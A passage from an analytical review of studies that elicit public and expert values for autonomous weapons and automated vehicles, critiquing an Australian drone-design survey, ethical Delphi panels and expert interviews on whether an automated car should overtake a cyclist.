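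| Seed-spreading clasp | 18 | 25 | 0 | 18 |
| Swarm mode | 10 | 16 | 3 | 0 |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues interpret the first cluster as people who want to get the technology right and the third as people who distrust it and prefer human solutions. The written explanations partly support this. However, the percentages in the "everyone" column add up to 193, so the average participant added fewer than two features. Anyone who chose human-assisted decisions had little budget left for other features, so the tight budget would explain some of the sharp separation between clusters. The standard model also assumes that, within a cluster, choosing one feature doesn't affect the chance of choosing another, and a budget breaks that assumption.

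The clusters also match people's stated opinions only loosely. In the first cluster, 30% had opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 36% in the second and 42% in the third. Given the cluster sizes, about half of all opponents were in the first cluster, where nobody added human-assisted decisions. A designer who assumed that opponents of autonomous weapons wanted a human in the loop would have misjudged many of them.

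People's choices for one machine also poorly predicted their choices for the other. Of those who had left the submarine fully autonomous, 23% added human-assisted decisions to the drone, compared with about 30% of everyone else.

### Why people wanted video recordings

Video recordings, which the researchers had included mainly to represent accountability, were the most popular feature for the armed drone, and 40% of Australians were willing to pay for them. In their written explanations, participants said they wanted recordings to check whether the drone had hit the right target, settle disputes, document war crimes or improve the next version. According to Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, they rarely mentioned accountability, so the explanations don't support interpreting the result as a preference for that value.

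Some participants mentioned accountability, and one called recordings "Important for accountability, especially potential war crimes". Others came close without using the word, such as one who wanted evidence that "we" were not committing war crimes. The researchers classify many such answers as concerns about verifiability, but a person who wants proof for a dispute may well want somebody held to account, because a court can't judge a strike without evidence of what happened. Two researchers developed the categories from the answers of 300 participants and then applied them to 700. The article describes reasons as frequent or rare without giving counts, so the share of the 40% who wanted accountability is unknown.

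People who wanted recordings for engineering purposes need a different requirement from those who were thinking of war crimes. Engineers can learn from footage that never leaves the manufacturer, but a war crimes investigation needs footage that the armed forces cannot delete and that an outside body can demand. Participants in the Group Decision Room had proposed releasing the videos to a third party, but the survey feature was called only "video recordings of bombings". The survey's seven features did not include the decision log, the designated human who would answer for the bombings, or a forum to question that person.

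Emergency communication was just as ambiguous. One participant wanted it in case of friendly fire. Others wrote about bushfires that had cut off their internet and phones, or about poor reception in remote areas. The same 39% therefore seems to include both people who wanted to protect troops and residents who wanted to hear from the emergency services.

Participants mostly wanted human-assisted decisions as a way to prevent mistakes, and some wanted them to ensure accountability, but the researchers treated human control as a value in itself. So a count of accountability based on video recordings includes people who weren't thinking of accountability and misses those who wanted human control for that reason.

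Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recognise this mismatch and conclude that surveys of this kind need written explanations. They add that few participants disagreed with how the researchers had translated values into features. For the drone, this is weak evidence that participants accepted the translation, because the main screen showed only the features. Participants had to click an information button to see which values a feature was supposed to serve, and anyone who didn't click was unlikely to object.

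Other work on participatory value evaluation allows each option to be linked to more than one value. In 2020, residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân distributed 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) uses the points and explanations to estimate which values each resident prefers. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) uses results for 876 of these residents. Each resident's results include a ranking of five values and a table with a 1 where a value is relevant to a policy and a 0 where it isn't. A similar table for the drone could mark video recordings as relevant to accountability for one participant, reliability for another and both for a third.

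### Does a budget correct for inflated values?

The main argument for the Australian method is that earlier surveys exaggerate how much people care about each value, because they asked people to rate or approve autonomous weapons without giving anything up. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call this hypothetical bias. Every value is important in the abstract, so respondents rate them all highly. Designers learn little from such ratings because they have limited money, weight and time. Participants who have to give up batteries to get human control show which of the two they want more.

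The last part of this argument is right and addresses a real weakness. Most of the Australian officer cadets, for example, had rated every risk on their list as at least somewhat important. An engineer can't use ratings like these to decide what to leave out. Participants in the design survey noticed the difference too, and one was pleased to be asked about compromise because "Noone ever wants to discuss compromise".

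It is less clear that the budget corrected a bias. Economists usually use "hypothetical bias" to mean the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. The Australians were spending imaginary money on a drone that would not be built, so their choices were still hypothetical. The budget addressed a separate problem by preventing them from choosing everything.

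The survey also can't show how large the inflation was, because nobody rated the same features without a budget. A simple test would have given a random half of the sample a rating scale and the other half the cost meter. If human-assisted decisions came third of seven in one half and fourth in the other, the simpler rating scale would have been good enough for ranking. The study compares the designs only with the direct question about autonomous weapons, which measures support for a technology rather than how important a value is to people.

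Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that hypothetical bias may explain why the Dutch and Japanese surveys reached opposite results. But both surveys share this weakness, so it can't by itself explain the difference, and the Japanese respondents did see the consequences of their choice as casualty numbers. The researchers also count the Dutch expert panels among the studies without constraints, although the panellists had to rank six options and so could not put all of them first.

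### Prices, defaults and the missing option to refuse

A budget makes the results depend on prices, which the researchers set with the help of experts. For example, a hypothetical participant has a budget of 100 and wants the combination of features with the highest total value.

| Feature | Value to the participant | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-assisted decisions | 10 | 70 |
| Extra batteries | 7 | 40 |
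| Emergency communication | 6 | 40 |
| Video recordings | 4 | 30 |

The best affordable combination is human-assisted decisions with video recordings, which costs exactly 100 and has a value of 14. If the experts had priced human-assisted decisions at 75, the participant could not afford both. Human-assisted decisions alone are worth 10, while batteries and communication together are worth 13 and cost 80, so the participant would buy those instead. The design would then lack human control, even though it is still the feature this participant values most.

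The 28% who bought human-assisted decisions for the drone are therefore those who wanted them at that price, with those alternatives. Realistic prices are useful to a defence ministry that will face similar ones, but they are a poor basis for the claim by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues that the trade-offs revealed "the participants' hierarchy of values". To separate values from prices, researchers could vary the prices at random between participants and see how quickly people give up each feature as its price rises.

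The starting design also matters, because people often leave a default as it is. Both machines were autonomous by default, and adding human control cost money. The researchers could equally have started with a submarine that always needed human permission to act, and charged participants for the testing needed to let it act alone. That version might have produced far fewer autonomous submarines from the same population.

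The menu also let participants improve the drone but not reject it, whereas the Dutch panels could say that no version was acceptable. In the Australian survey, someone who didn't want to help design an autonomous submarine could leave every slider alone, but the data would then show a preference for a fully autonomous submarine. A "don't build this" button, with a box for the reason, would have distinguished these people from those who weren't interested. Without one, they could object only in their answers to the direct question and in their written explanations.

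One participant suspected the opposite bias and accused the researchers of trying to show that people don't want autonomous drones. Another thought the questions were too technical for ordinary people. UNSW Canberra had advertised the survey as "a simplified design game" for everybody. A game makes a technical subject more approachable, but it also requires players to accept its aim, which here was to build a better weapon within budget.

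Despite these problems, the survey is unusual in having a definite procedure for conflicts between values. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviews 37 studies that apply value sensitive design to AI. It finds that researchers rarely use an explicit method for such conflicts, and it names the Australian survey as an exception. It also finds that few studies have a structured method for translating values into requirements. The survey is less exceptional in this respect, because its researchers did part of the translation themselves before any citizen saw the result.

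Even a perfect survey would not settle what the armed forces should do with its results. In *How to build a campfire?*, about a project to change the heating of a neighbourhood in Utrecht, van Uffelen, ten Caat and colleagues (2026) argue that adding up preferences does not show what is just. People may be misinformed or protecting their own interests, and some of those affected may have had no say. Van Uffelen and colleagues also warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation justifies a decision only by pointing out that people took part.

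The warning applies easily to weapons. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires the armed forces to use AI lawfully and in line with values-based principles. If a project team had to decide whether a submarine that asks permission only below 99% certainty satisfies those principles, it could cite the 61% of Australians who chose that setting. The team would still have to show that the 99% figure is accurate in tests at sea, that the risk to divers is acceptable, and that someone will be held accountable for a wrongful detonation.

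## A Delphi study of professionals on automated vehicles

Carmakers, taxi companies, councils and national regulators each make some of the decisions about automated vehicles in a city, so none of them has as much control as a defence ministry deciding whether to buy an autonomous submarine and where to send it. Their decisions also affect many people who never ride in an automated vehicle. Soh and Martens (2022), in *Value dimensions of autonomous vehicle implementation through the Ethical Delphi*, asked professionals about these wider effects on cities and societies. They used a variant of the Delphi method that collects reasons and maps disagreement.

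### From estimates to reasons

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for a US Air Force project. They asked experts to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. In a forecasting Delphi of this kind, the experts revise their estimates over several rounds until the answers hardly change, and the organisers average the final estimates.

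Averaging experts' answers makes much less sense for moral questions than for questions with a correct number, where errors in different directions partly cancel out. If half a panel wants to ban private automated cars from a city centre and the other half wants to allow them, admitting half the cars would satisfy neither group.

The ethical version comes from biotechnology. According to EST-Frame's *Ethical Bio-TA Tools project*, it was one of four tools that six European institutes produced with funding from the European Commission. *Developing the ethical delphi* (2007) presents it as a way to set out the ethical issues that a new technology raises, so that policymakers can take them into account. It keeps the anonymity and the repeated rounds, but panellists comment on each other's values and arguments, and the organisers map where the panel agrees and where it doesn't. A panel that ends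 as divided as it began can still have succeeded if policymakers now understand what divides it. (Value deliberation, which Verdiesen and Dignum used with weapons experts, is a relative in which participants talk to each other directly.)

Forecasters don't always aim for consensus either. In *The expected speed and impacts of vehicle automation*, which they called a "Dissensus Delphi", Hopkins and Schwanen (2023) asked UK professionals how soon 15% of new vehicles would be automated and what the effects would be. Opinions remained diverse after participants had seen what the others expected, and the researchers arranged them by how optimistic and how certain people were. They treat the results as exploratory because they had trouble recruiting participants. Sales figures will eventually show which of these professionals were right about the speed of adoption, but not whether a city should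 have welcomed the vehicles.

Both kinds of Delphi depend on whoever writes the summaries between rounds. McKiernan (2007) warns that facilitators must analyse the opinions without bias and distribute them evenly, and that there is little transparent reporting to show whether they do. The risk of bias is probably greater in an ethical Delphi, because one researcher may summarise a paragraph about taxis as a concern for access and another as a concern for freedom, whereas anyone who calculates the median of twenty numbers gets the same result.

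*Developing the ethical delphi* lists transparency and openness to criticism as strengths of the method. This is only partly true, because outsiders can criticise the published arguments but can't tell whether an anonymous argument against regulation came from someone who sells cars. In a small professional community, panellists may still recognise each other's views.

### What the professionals argued

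Soh and Martens wanted to know whether professionals reason ethically about automated vehicles and, if so, which values they use. The professionals gave a range of ethical arguments based on different values. The researchers ranked these values by how important respondents seemed to find them, then sorted them into four groups: dominant, important but neglected, less prioritised, and less elucidated, meaning respondents had not made them very clear.

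The "important but neglected" group is the most useful for a value hierarchy. A plain ranking shows how much a value matters to people but not whether anyone is acting on it. Designers are most likely to leave out a value that professionals consider important but rarely discuss.

The finding that professionals reason ethically is weaker than it sounds, because people asked for ethical arguments will usually give some, whether or not they use such arguments at work. The same two researchers dealt with this problem better in a follow-up, *Public values in the socio-technical construction of autonomous vehicle futures* (2023). They interviewed 20 professionals in Israel from government, companies, non-governmental organisations and universities. Most of each interview was about the person's work and opinions, including what would happen if central Tel Aviv had a zone reserved for automated vehicles.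 The interviewer asked directly about values only in the last part, so any values that came up earlier were unprompted.

The researchers identified 16 values in the transcripts and mapped them by how much recognition each received and how much people disagreed about it. The table shows most of them.

| | Little disagreement | More disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Often raised** | Safety; economic growth; innovation | Efficiency; governance; collaboration between sectors |
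| **Seldom raised** | Technological accountability and transparency; citizenship and democracy; public space and civic life; environmental sustainability; privacy | Spatial equity and access; social equity and inclusiveness; balance of power; freedom and choice |

The case for safety was easy to make. One developer expected fewer accidents caused by human error and aggressive driving, and a government consultant hoped to reduce road deaths from a few hundred a year towards zero. But *Public values in the socio-technical construction of autonomous vehicle futures*, referring to the Delphi study, describes how a value like safety can become an "overwhelming argument" that crowds out other values. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, there seems to be little reason to keep them off the road, and the discussion may end before anyone asks which neighbourhoods they will serve.

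The interviewees argued most about efficiency, although they all wanted it. One, from a non-governmental organisation, had calculated that automated vehicles could not match the capacity of Tel Aviv's buses. Another, from a private company, still believed strongly in shared automated vehicles but had become more aware of their disadvantages after reading new research and talking to colleagues. Several said that people were coming to agree that relying too much on shared vehicles, at the expense of mass transit, would be inefficient.

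In van de Poel's terms, the two sides disagreed partly about what efficiency means and partly about facts. Evidence can settle the factual disagreement. New research and conversations with colleagues led these professionals to reconsider their views, roughly as a second Delphi round is meant to do.

Disagreement about equity was more fundamental, because respondents differed on how much it should count. A respondent from a government-owned company argued that mobility belongs "up there" with health and education and that everyone should get a guaranteed minimum of service. Another pointed out that 30% of Israeli families have no car, while discussions of transport focus on car owners and the time they could save. A government official had noticed that most companies wanted to test five-seat cars, even though automated mass transit would do more good. The official said this was because the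 people who develop and invest in the technology drive to work, so "they dream of a Mercedes which is autonomous".

The researchers gave a value low recognition on the map if people seldom raised it, but also if people explicitly said that it received too little attention. Someone who complains that nobody plans for disabled passengers clearly recognises inclusiveness, and that complaint is a reason to put the value near the top of a hierarchy. From the map alone, a designer can't distinguish such a value from one that didn't occur to anyone.

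### Accountability without an argument

Accountability came up in the interviews, but not often. A public official described the technology as a black box for anyone who isn't a technologist. Regulators struggle to verify manufacturers' claims and to work out who is legally liable. In Bovens's terms, the manufacturer is the actor and the regulator is the forum, so this picture of accountability is more complete than those from most of the weapons studies. The official worried that the forum exists but can't ask good questions. A norm might therefore require manufacturers to support their safety claims with evidence that a regulator can check, and a design requirement might specify test records detailed enough for an outside laboratory to rerun the tests.

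Accountability caused little disagreement because hardly anyone discussed it. *Public values in the socio-technical construction of autonomous vehicle futures* says the same of all the values in the bottom-left group of the table, and warns that apparent agreement on such values can hide untested assumptions. A panel that looked only for low disagreement would have grouped accountability with safety.

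The paper does not include human control over the vehicle among the values it discusses. The interviewees worried more about who controls the transport system. A city official complained that automated vehicles will affect big cities first, but the city has no authority to plan, regulate or finance transport services. The Delphi study was also about the social and spatial effects of widespread use. The two studies help a good deal in deciding whom an automated taxi service should reach, but very little in deciding who should be held responsible for a crash.

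Other researchers have asked professionals about responsibility in single interviews or questionnaires. Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025), in *‘That’s just weird’*, interviewed 46 experts, who felt that humans will ultimately be responsible for how automated vehicles behave in collisions. Those humans could still be the carmaker's engineers, the regulator who approved the car or its owner. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) asked 34 people at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine ambulances whose crews don't have to steer or brake, and asked them about responsibility for crashes.

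An ethical Delphi would suit this subject. In the first round, panellists could say who should answer for a crash and why. In the second, they could read each other's arguments and say to whom that person should answer and what records that person should provide.

### From "the entire city" to a waiting time

The best example of a norm in the Israeli interviews concerned electric scooters. Private companies ran shared scooters in Tel Aviv that shut down at the edge of the service area, which often excluded poorer neighbourhoods because the operators feared vandalism and theft. The city outlawed the practice. One official described the rule as requiring a service to operate in the entire city "or not at all". Officials treated the episode as a lesson for automated vehicles.

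This fits a value hierarchy well. The value is spatial equity, and the norm is that a service must cover the whole city. A requirement could be that the booking software accepts trips from every address within the city limits, which an inspector could check in an afternoon.

The requirement is not sufficient, though. Suppose a taxi company accepts trips from everywhere, but customers in the centre wait five minutes and customers in the outskirts wait 50. If 90% of trips start in the centre, the average wait is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 minutes, so the company would meet a citywide target of ten minutes despite the long waits in the outskirts. A better requirement would limit the average wait in the worst-served district.

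The norm itself is also debatable. If a company responds to "the entire city or not at all" by leaving, people in the centre lose a service and people in the outskirts gain nothing. Someone who understands equity as equal treatment might accept that. Another interviewee wanted a guaranteed minimum, which would let a company offer more in the centre as long as every district got enough. Both norms serve equity, but they rest on different conceptions of it, and a designer has to choose between them.

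A Delphi panel can reveal such alternatives and collect the arguments for each. But the scooter rule would not be justified just because 18 of 20 panellists chose it. Some might support it out of fairness, while a large taxi company might support it because smaller rivals can't afford to cover the whole city. The panellists might also all overlook the same thing, as the developers who drive to work seem to, and lay road users would not be there to point it out. Experts on traffic flow know more than other people about what a rule will do, but this doesn't give them special authority on how much fairness is worth.

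*Autonomous vehicle adoption and supply chain social sustainability* reports a three-round Delphi study in which 39 experts from industry and academia gathered and evaluated actions that organisations take to address the social effects of automated vehicles in supply chains. The study produced eight categories of actions, which the researchers checked and extended in 14 interviews. These categories are closer to the lower layers of a hierarchy than a list of values is. But the study has a related limit, because what organisations already do is weak evidence of what they should do, particularly as the researchers had to add "reputation", which matters mainly to the company itself, to the usual categories of social sustainability.

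*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, a Delphi study on testing software that screens children for eye disease, shows how a panel can turn opinions into norms. Its organisers ran a survey, then a second survey that included a summary of the first, and looked for both agreement and dissent. The panel then met online to review the statements it agreed on and develop recommendations. The meeting lets panellists work on the wording together, but they lose some of the protection of anonymity.

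Organisers can also test whether panellists still agree when they apply a principle to a specific case. *The use of vignettes within a Delphi exercise* (2010), a paper on healthcare ethics, considers combining Delphi rounds with vignettes, which are short descriptions of cases. It accepts that empirical data cannot answer moral questions, and adds that even an established principle needs interpretation before anyone can apply it. A panel on automated vehicles might first agree that everyone should have access to transport. The organisers could then describe a town that wants to replace a half-empty evening bus with automated taxis, which would be faster for most passengers but unusable for two regular passengers in wheelchairs. Panellists who all endorsed access might well disagree about whether the town should go ahead, and their reasons would be much more useful for writing a norm than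 their earlier agreement.

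## Expert interviews on everyday driving decisions

A car behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line can stay there or break a traffic rule by crossing the line to overtake. Drivers face choices like this all the time, without the deaths at stake in the famous dilemmas about automated cars. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026) put this case to experts in *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*. The researchers started from the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and tried to identify those reasons. Their article revises a preprint of the same title (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), which drew noticeably different conclusions from the same interviews.

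### Eighteen experts and a video

The researchers, all at Delft University of Technology, invited 35 experts, and 18 took part. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. (The article's figure of seven countries covers everyone invited.) Their fields included motion planning, safety testing, ethics and traffic psychology, but only one participant specialised in law.

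The online interviews began with three open questions: what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects it should consider, and how these might affect the plan. The experts then watched a short video with a written description. In it, a passenger is on the way to an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps its speed. The road has double yellow lines, which vehicles may not cross. The car catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. No safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty.

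The interviewer asked what everyone on the road would do next and why, what else might influence them, and when their intentions might conflict. Finally, the experts ranked the intentions of three people by importance: the passenger, who wants to get to the office on time; the cyclist, who wants a safe distance from the car; and the road policymaker, who wants the car and the cyclist to stay in their lanes for everyone's safety.

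To analyse the open answers, the researchers separated the behaviour an expert recommended, such as slowing down near pedestrians, from the reason for it, such as protecting people who are easily hurt. If an expert gave no explicit reason, the researchers inferred one from context. They sorted the reasons into four layers taken from earlier work on meaningful human control: normative (moral values, laws and social expectations), strategic (goals for the trip), tactical (manoeuvres) and operational (immediate actions such as braking). Within each layer, they grouped similar reasons into categories.

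Several coders sorted the reasons into layers independently before comparing results. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.77 for moral reasons and 0.62 for tactical ones, but only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.00 to 0.18 for operational ones. The coders then settled every disagreement by discussion, but another team could easily have put many of the reasons in different layers.

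### Thirteen reasons

The open questions produced 13 categories of reasons. The last column counts the experts whom the article's summary table cites for each.

| Reason | Example of what the car should do | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction management | Work out what others intend and signal its own plans | 9 |
| Safety | Leave extra room when something blocks the view | 8 |
| Rule compliance | Obey signals and behave like a "good driver" | 6 |
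| Fairness | Protect people equally, whatever their wealth | 6 |
| Social appropriateness | Drive politely and avoid threatening movements | 5 |
| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking | 4 |
| Efficiency | Avoid hesitation that holds up traffic | 3 |
| Cultural adaptation | Follow local habits about who gives way | 2 |
| Environmental impact | Keep traffic flowing smoothly to cut emissions | 1 |
| Acceptance | Drive in a way that passengers will accept over time | 1 |
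| Continuous control | Monitor its surroundings at all times | 1 |
| Control transition | Warn the driver in good time before handing over | 1 |
| Vigilance and readiness | Not rely on a driver staying alert | 1 |

These numbers show how many experts raised each reason, not how important they thought it was. They also give some reason to doubt that 18 interviews were enough. Suryana and colleagues point out that no new category appeared after the 14th interview, but five of the 13 categories came from only one expert each, so one more interview with the right person could well have added another.

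One social scientist said that cyclists in the Netherlands usually keep going unless a pedestrian clearly steps into the road, while people in California might consider the same behaviour improper or even immoral. People in both places could agree that nobody should get hurt and still expect a car to behave differently at a crossing.

### Follow or overtake?

In the cyclist case, the experts who expected the car to stay behind mostly mentioned the double yellow lines and safety. Five others expected a human to take over and overtake, usually because of the meeting or frustration at the slow pace.

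The interviewer asked what would happen, but some experts also said, without being asked, what should happen. The article cites six who thought the car should overtake and one, the legal specialist, who thought it should stay behind. The six argued that a long queue behind a bicycle frustrates other drivers and may lead to risky behaviour, that stop-and-go traffic raises emissions, and that cyclists find it stressful to have a car close behind them. One of the six, a human-factors researcher, had earlier argued that a car should follow the traffic rules when moral guidance is unclear, which suggests that people who endorse a rule in general may be willing to break it in a specific case.

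Experts cited safety both for and against overtaking. One wanted the car to stay behind because overtaking is risky, while another wanted it to overtake because disrupting traffic is risky. Although they shared this value, they disagreed about which action serves it, which is partly a factual question that traffic data could help to answer.

The experts also pictured different situations. One from the United Kingdom said that drivers there may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, so that expert saw no conflict with the law. Others assumed that a driver could take over, although the description included only a passenger. It also left out how far the double lines continue. If the car normally drives at 50 km/h and the cyclist at 25 km/h, each kilometre behind the bicycle delays the passenger by 72 seconds. Avoiding that delay is a weak reason to break the law if the lines end around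 the next bend, but it becomes stronger if they continue for ten kilometres.

### What the ranking supports

Seventeen of the eighteen experts ranked the three people's intentions. The other refused, arguing that legal and safety obligations should settle the matter. The article reports only how many experts gave each person each rank, but readers can work out the complete rankings from these totals because nobody put the passenger first or the cyclist last.

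| Ranking, most important first | Experts |
| --- | --- |
| Cyclist, passenger, policymaker | 7 |
| Cyclist, policymaker, passenger | 5 |
| Policymaker, cyclist, passenger | 5 |

Suryana and colleagues conclude that the safety of vulnerable road users comes first, safety through general rules second and individual convenience last. This summarizes the group correctly, since 12 of the 17 experts ranked the cyclist above the policymaker and 10 ranked the policymaker above the passenger. But only five experts gave that full order, and the most common ranking put the policymaker last.

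The wording also made the result rather likely, because it gave the cyclist a concern about safety and the passenger a concern about punctuality. An expert who put the passenger first would have been saying that a meeting matters more than somebody's safety. Experts might have given the passenger more priority if the passenger had been on the way to hospital.

A later part of the questionnaire shows why the bottom two places matter. It described three things the car could do:

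- stay behind, which respects the wishes of the cyclist and the policymaker;
- overtake within its own lane, which respects those of the passenger and the policymaker;
- overtake in the opposite lane, which respects those of the passenger and the cyclist.

Anyone who puts the cyclist first will reject the second option. The choice between the other two depends on whether the passenger or the policymaker matters more. Ten of the 17 experts ranked the policymaker higher, so by the questionnaire's descriptions of the options, a majority should have preferred to stay behind.

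The experts may not have reasoned this way, since several thought that overtaking would also help the cyclist and the drivers behind. The researchers asked them to rank the three options, but neither version of the article reports their rankings. The rankings would have been the most direct evidence of whether the experts wanted the car to cross the line.

### The framework and its two versions

From the interviews, the researchers drew three guidelines for situations like this one, and they changed them considerably between the two versions.

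| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First guideline | Safety always comes first | The safety of the most vulnerable road users comes before the interests of better-protected people, including passengers |
| Second guideline | Where strict obedience to the law gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, the car should act pragmatically, if safety is fully maintained | The car obeys the law by default, but limited deviations may be justified to protect vulnerable road users or collective interests, if safety is fully maintained |
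| Third guideline | The car obeys the law by default, but limited deviations may be justified when a rule conflicts with more important values | Any deviation should serve the public good and not just the convenience of the car's occupants |

The 2025 version might let the car cross the double lines to get its passenger to a meeting, because efficiency is one of the values that justify pragmatic action. The 2026 version allows this only if other people also benefit. Most of the change is probably because the 2026 version also analyses the ranking task, which the 2025 version had set aside.

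The reasons, the predictions, the rankings and the most important condition came from the interviews. Experts who accepted overtaking usually added the condition that the opposite lane had to be clear or the car had to leave the cyclist enough room. The researchers added the four layers, the intentions of the three people and some of the unstated reasons. They also inferred priorities from the experts' explanations. For example, if an expert accepted crossing the line because it would relieve the cyclist, they concluded that the cyclist's comfort mattered more than the rule.

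The guidelines are the researchers' synthesis. Most reasons experts gave for overtaking concerned other road users, which fits the public-good guideline, but the article cites nobody who proposed it as a rule. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their reading of the priorities is partly subjective, and they limit the 2026 principle to the cyclist case until further research tests it elsewhere.

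In a value hierarchy, the guidelines belong in the middle layer as norms. An engineer would struggle with the phrase "fully maintained" because no overtaking manoeuvre is free of risk. In interviews reported by Suryana and colleagues in 2025, one expert said that a car that had to avoid all risk might never move.

A design requirement would need a number, such as how much clear road the car must detect before it pulls out to pass a cyclist. Suppose the car drives at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and the cyclist rides at 7. If the car pulls out 15 metres behind the bicycle and returns 15 metres ahead of it, it has to gain 30 metres, which takes about 4.3 seconds. In that time the car travels 60 metres, and so does an oncoming car at the same speed. The car would therefore need to detect at least 120 metres of empty road, plus a margin for error. An inspector could test that requirement,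 whereas "safety is fully maintained" leaves the distance to whoever writes the software.

### When the driver's patience runs out

In a Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) turned the cyclist case into a computer simulation. The software gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for how well the car's behaviour fits the reasons of the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker. If any score drops below 0.7, the car plans a new route, and the software may temporarily relax the ban on driving in the opposite lane.

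| Person | What lowers the score |
| --- | --- |
| Driver | More than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist |
| Cyclist | A car closer than 8 metres, especially for more than 5 seconds |
| Policymaker | The car crossing the centre line |

Suryana based the distances and times on studies of cyclists and drivers. Once a driver has followed closely for more than 10 seconds, the driver's score is e^(−0.2(*t* − 10)), where *t* is the total time spent following closely, in seconds. The score falls below 0.7 after just under 12 seconds.

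Without this supervision, the simulated car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With it, the car began to overtake after about 11.5 seconds and reached its goal after 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dropped while the car was passing, and all three scores returned to 1 once it was back in its lane.

The driver's score triggered the manoeuvre, which fits badly with the interviews because no expert had put the passenger first. The 2026 guidelines also don't allow a car to break a rule just for its occupants' convenience. Yet the simulation uses the same threshold of 0.7 for all three people, so an impatient driver can trigger a new plan as easily as a frightened cyclist. The policymaker's score is also surprisingly tolerant, since its formula lets the car go about 1.8 metres over the line before the score falls below 0.7. The software therefore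 treats a legal prohibition as a preference that weakens gradually. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built the priorities from the interviews into such software.

A second simulation scored several possible paths past the cyclist and gave each person's reasons an adjustable weight. Small changes in the weights could switch the car from one path to another. Choosing the weights is therefore a moral decision, even though they look like technical settings.

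Neither simulation involved real road users, so they show that software can act on such scores, but not that the scores match what a cyclist feels with a car eight metres behind. Suryana used interviews with users of Tesla's partially automated driving systems and an experiment in a driving simulator to gather evidence from people, focusing on safety as the reason to be tracked. In the interviews, drivers' sense of safety and trust was related to how well the car followed their reasons. In the experiment, data on driving behaviour captured some aspects of tracking during specific encounters. This is useful evidence about drivers, but the cyclist's experience of the encounter remains untested.

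### Speaking for the cyclist and the passenger

The experts could speak with authority about some of the reasons. A specialist in motion planning knows what a car can detect behind a parked van, and a traffic psychologist knows how quickly people stop paying attention. Some had also studied road users or passengers. But nobody took part as a cyclist or a passenger, and the experts' views of what these people want were partly guesses.

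The cyclist's wishes are less obvious than the questionnaire suggested. It stated that the cyclist wants a safe distance, while three experts thought a car following closely would be stressful. Some cyclists may want the car to pass as soon as possible, while others may prefer it to wait for a wider stretch of road. An expert who ranks the cyclist first still has to decide which of these wishes the car should respond to.

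In another task, the researchers asked the experts to watch the car overtake by crossing part of the opposite lane. The experts had to imagine being the passenger, then the cyclist and then the policymaker, and rate from 0 to 100 how well the car considered that person's intention at seven moments. Real cyclists and passengers could rate the same clips. If their ratings differed from the experts', designers would know at which moments the experts had misjudged them.

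Experts ranked passengers low because the car protects them and because arriving on time matters less than safety. Both points are reasonable, but a passenger might also worry about being in the wrong lane when a lorry appears. The questionnaire listed punctuality as the passenger's only concern, so the experts could not consider this fear in their ranking.

### Who answers for crossing the line

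The interview study applies only half of the theory it starts from. It examines which reasons the car should track, but not whether anyone can trace the decision to a person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects. The 2026 guidelines make this omission more serious, because they allow a car to break a traffic law deliberately. If the car hits a motorcyclist coming round the bend, a court will want to know who decided that 120 metres of clear road was enough. It could be the engineer who set the number, the manager who approved it or the regulator who permitted it, and the guidelines don't help identify which.

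Some experts came close to discussing responsibility for the car's own violations. One wanted the car to record other drivers running red lights so that they can be held responsible, and similar records would be useful when the car itself breaks a rule. Another argued that a car should not blame inattentive users and that designers must provide a fallback for users' mistakes. The researchers classified this norm under fairness, although it concerns responsibility. Five experts expected a human to take over, which would make tracing fairly easy because the person at the wheel would be the one who crossed the line, but that reasoning does not apply when the car crosses by itself.

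From a log of the scores in Suryana's simulation, a court might learn that the car pulled out because the driver's score had fallen to 0.69. But it would also need to know who chose the threshold of 0.7 and whether that person understood what the car would do at that point. Driving data from the simulator experiment could not establish tracing either, because behaviour alone does not show whether somebody understands and accepts their responsibility.

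Making the person in the car responsible would be difficult too. In a proposition defended with the dissertation, Suryana argues that human operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, the more smoothly a car usually handles cyclists, the less responsible its driver will feel when it pulls out at the wrong moment.

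## Dutch and British workshops on automated driving

In March 2016, 25 professionals met in Delft to discuss, among other things, how "naughty" a self-driving car's software should be. If a parked vehicle blocks half the road, for example, a car that may never enter the opposite lane will stop and hold up the traffic behind it.

The meeting was part of the first of three exercises in which people discussed automated driving. The second, a British project, asked the public similar questions in 2022. The third, an expert workshop in Delft, led to a paper in 2025. All three produced recommendations, but only the British team published enough detail for readers to check its conclusions against participants' answers.

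### The seminars that recommended human control

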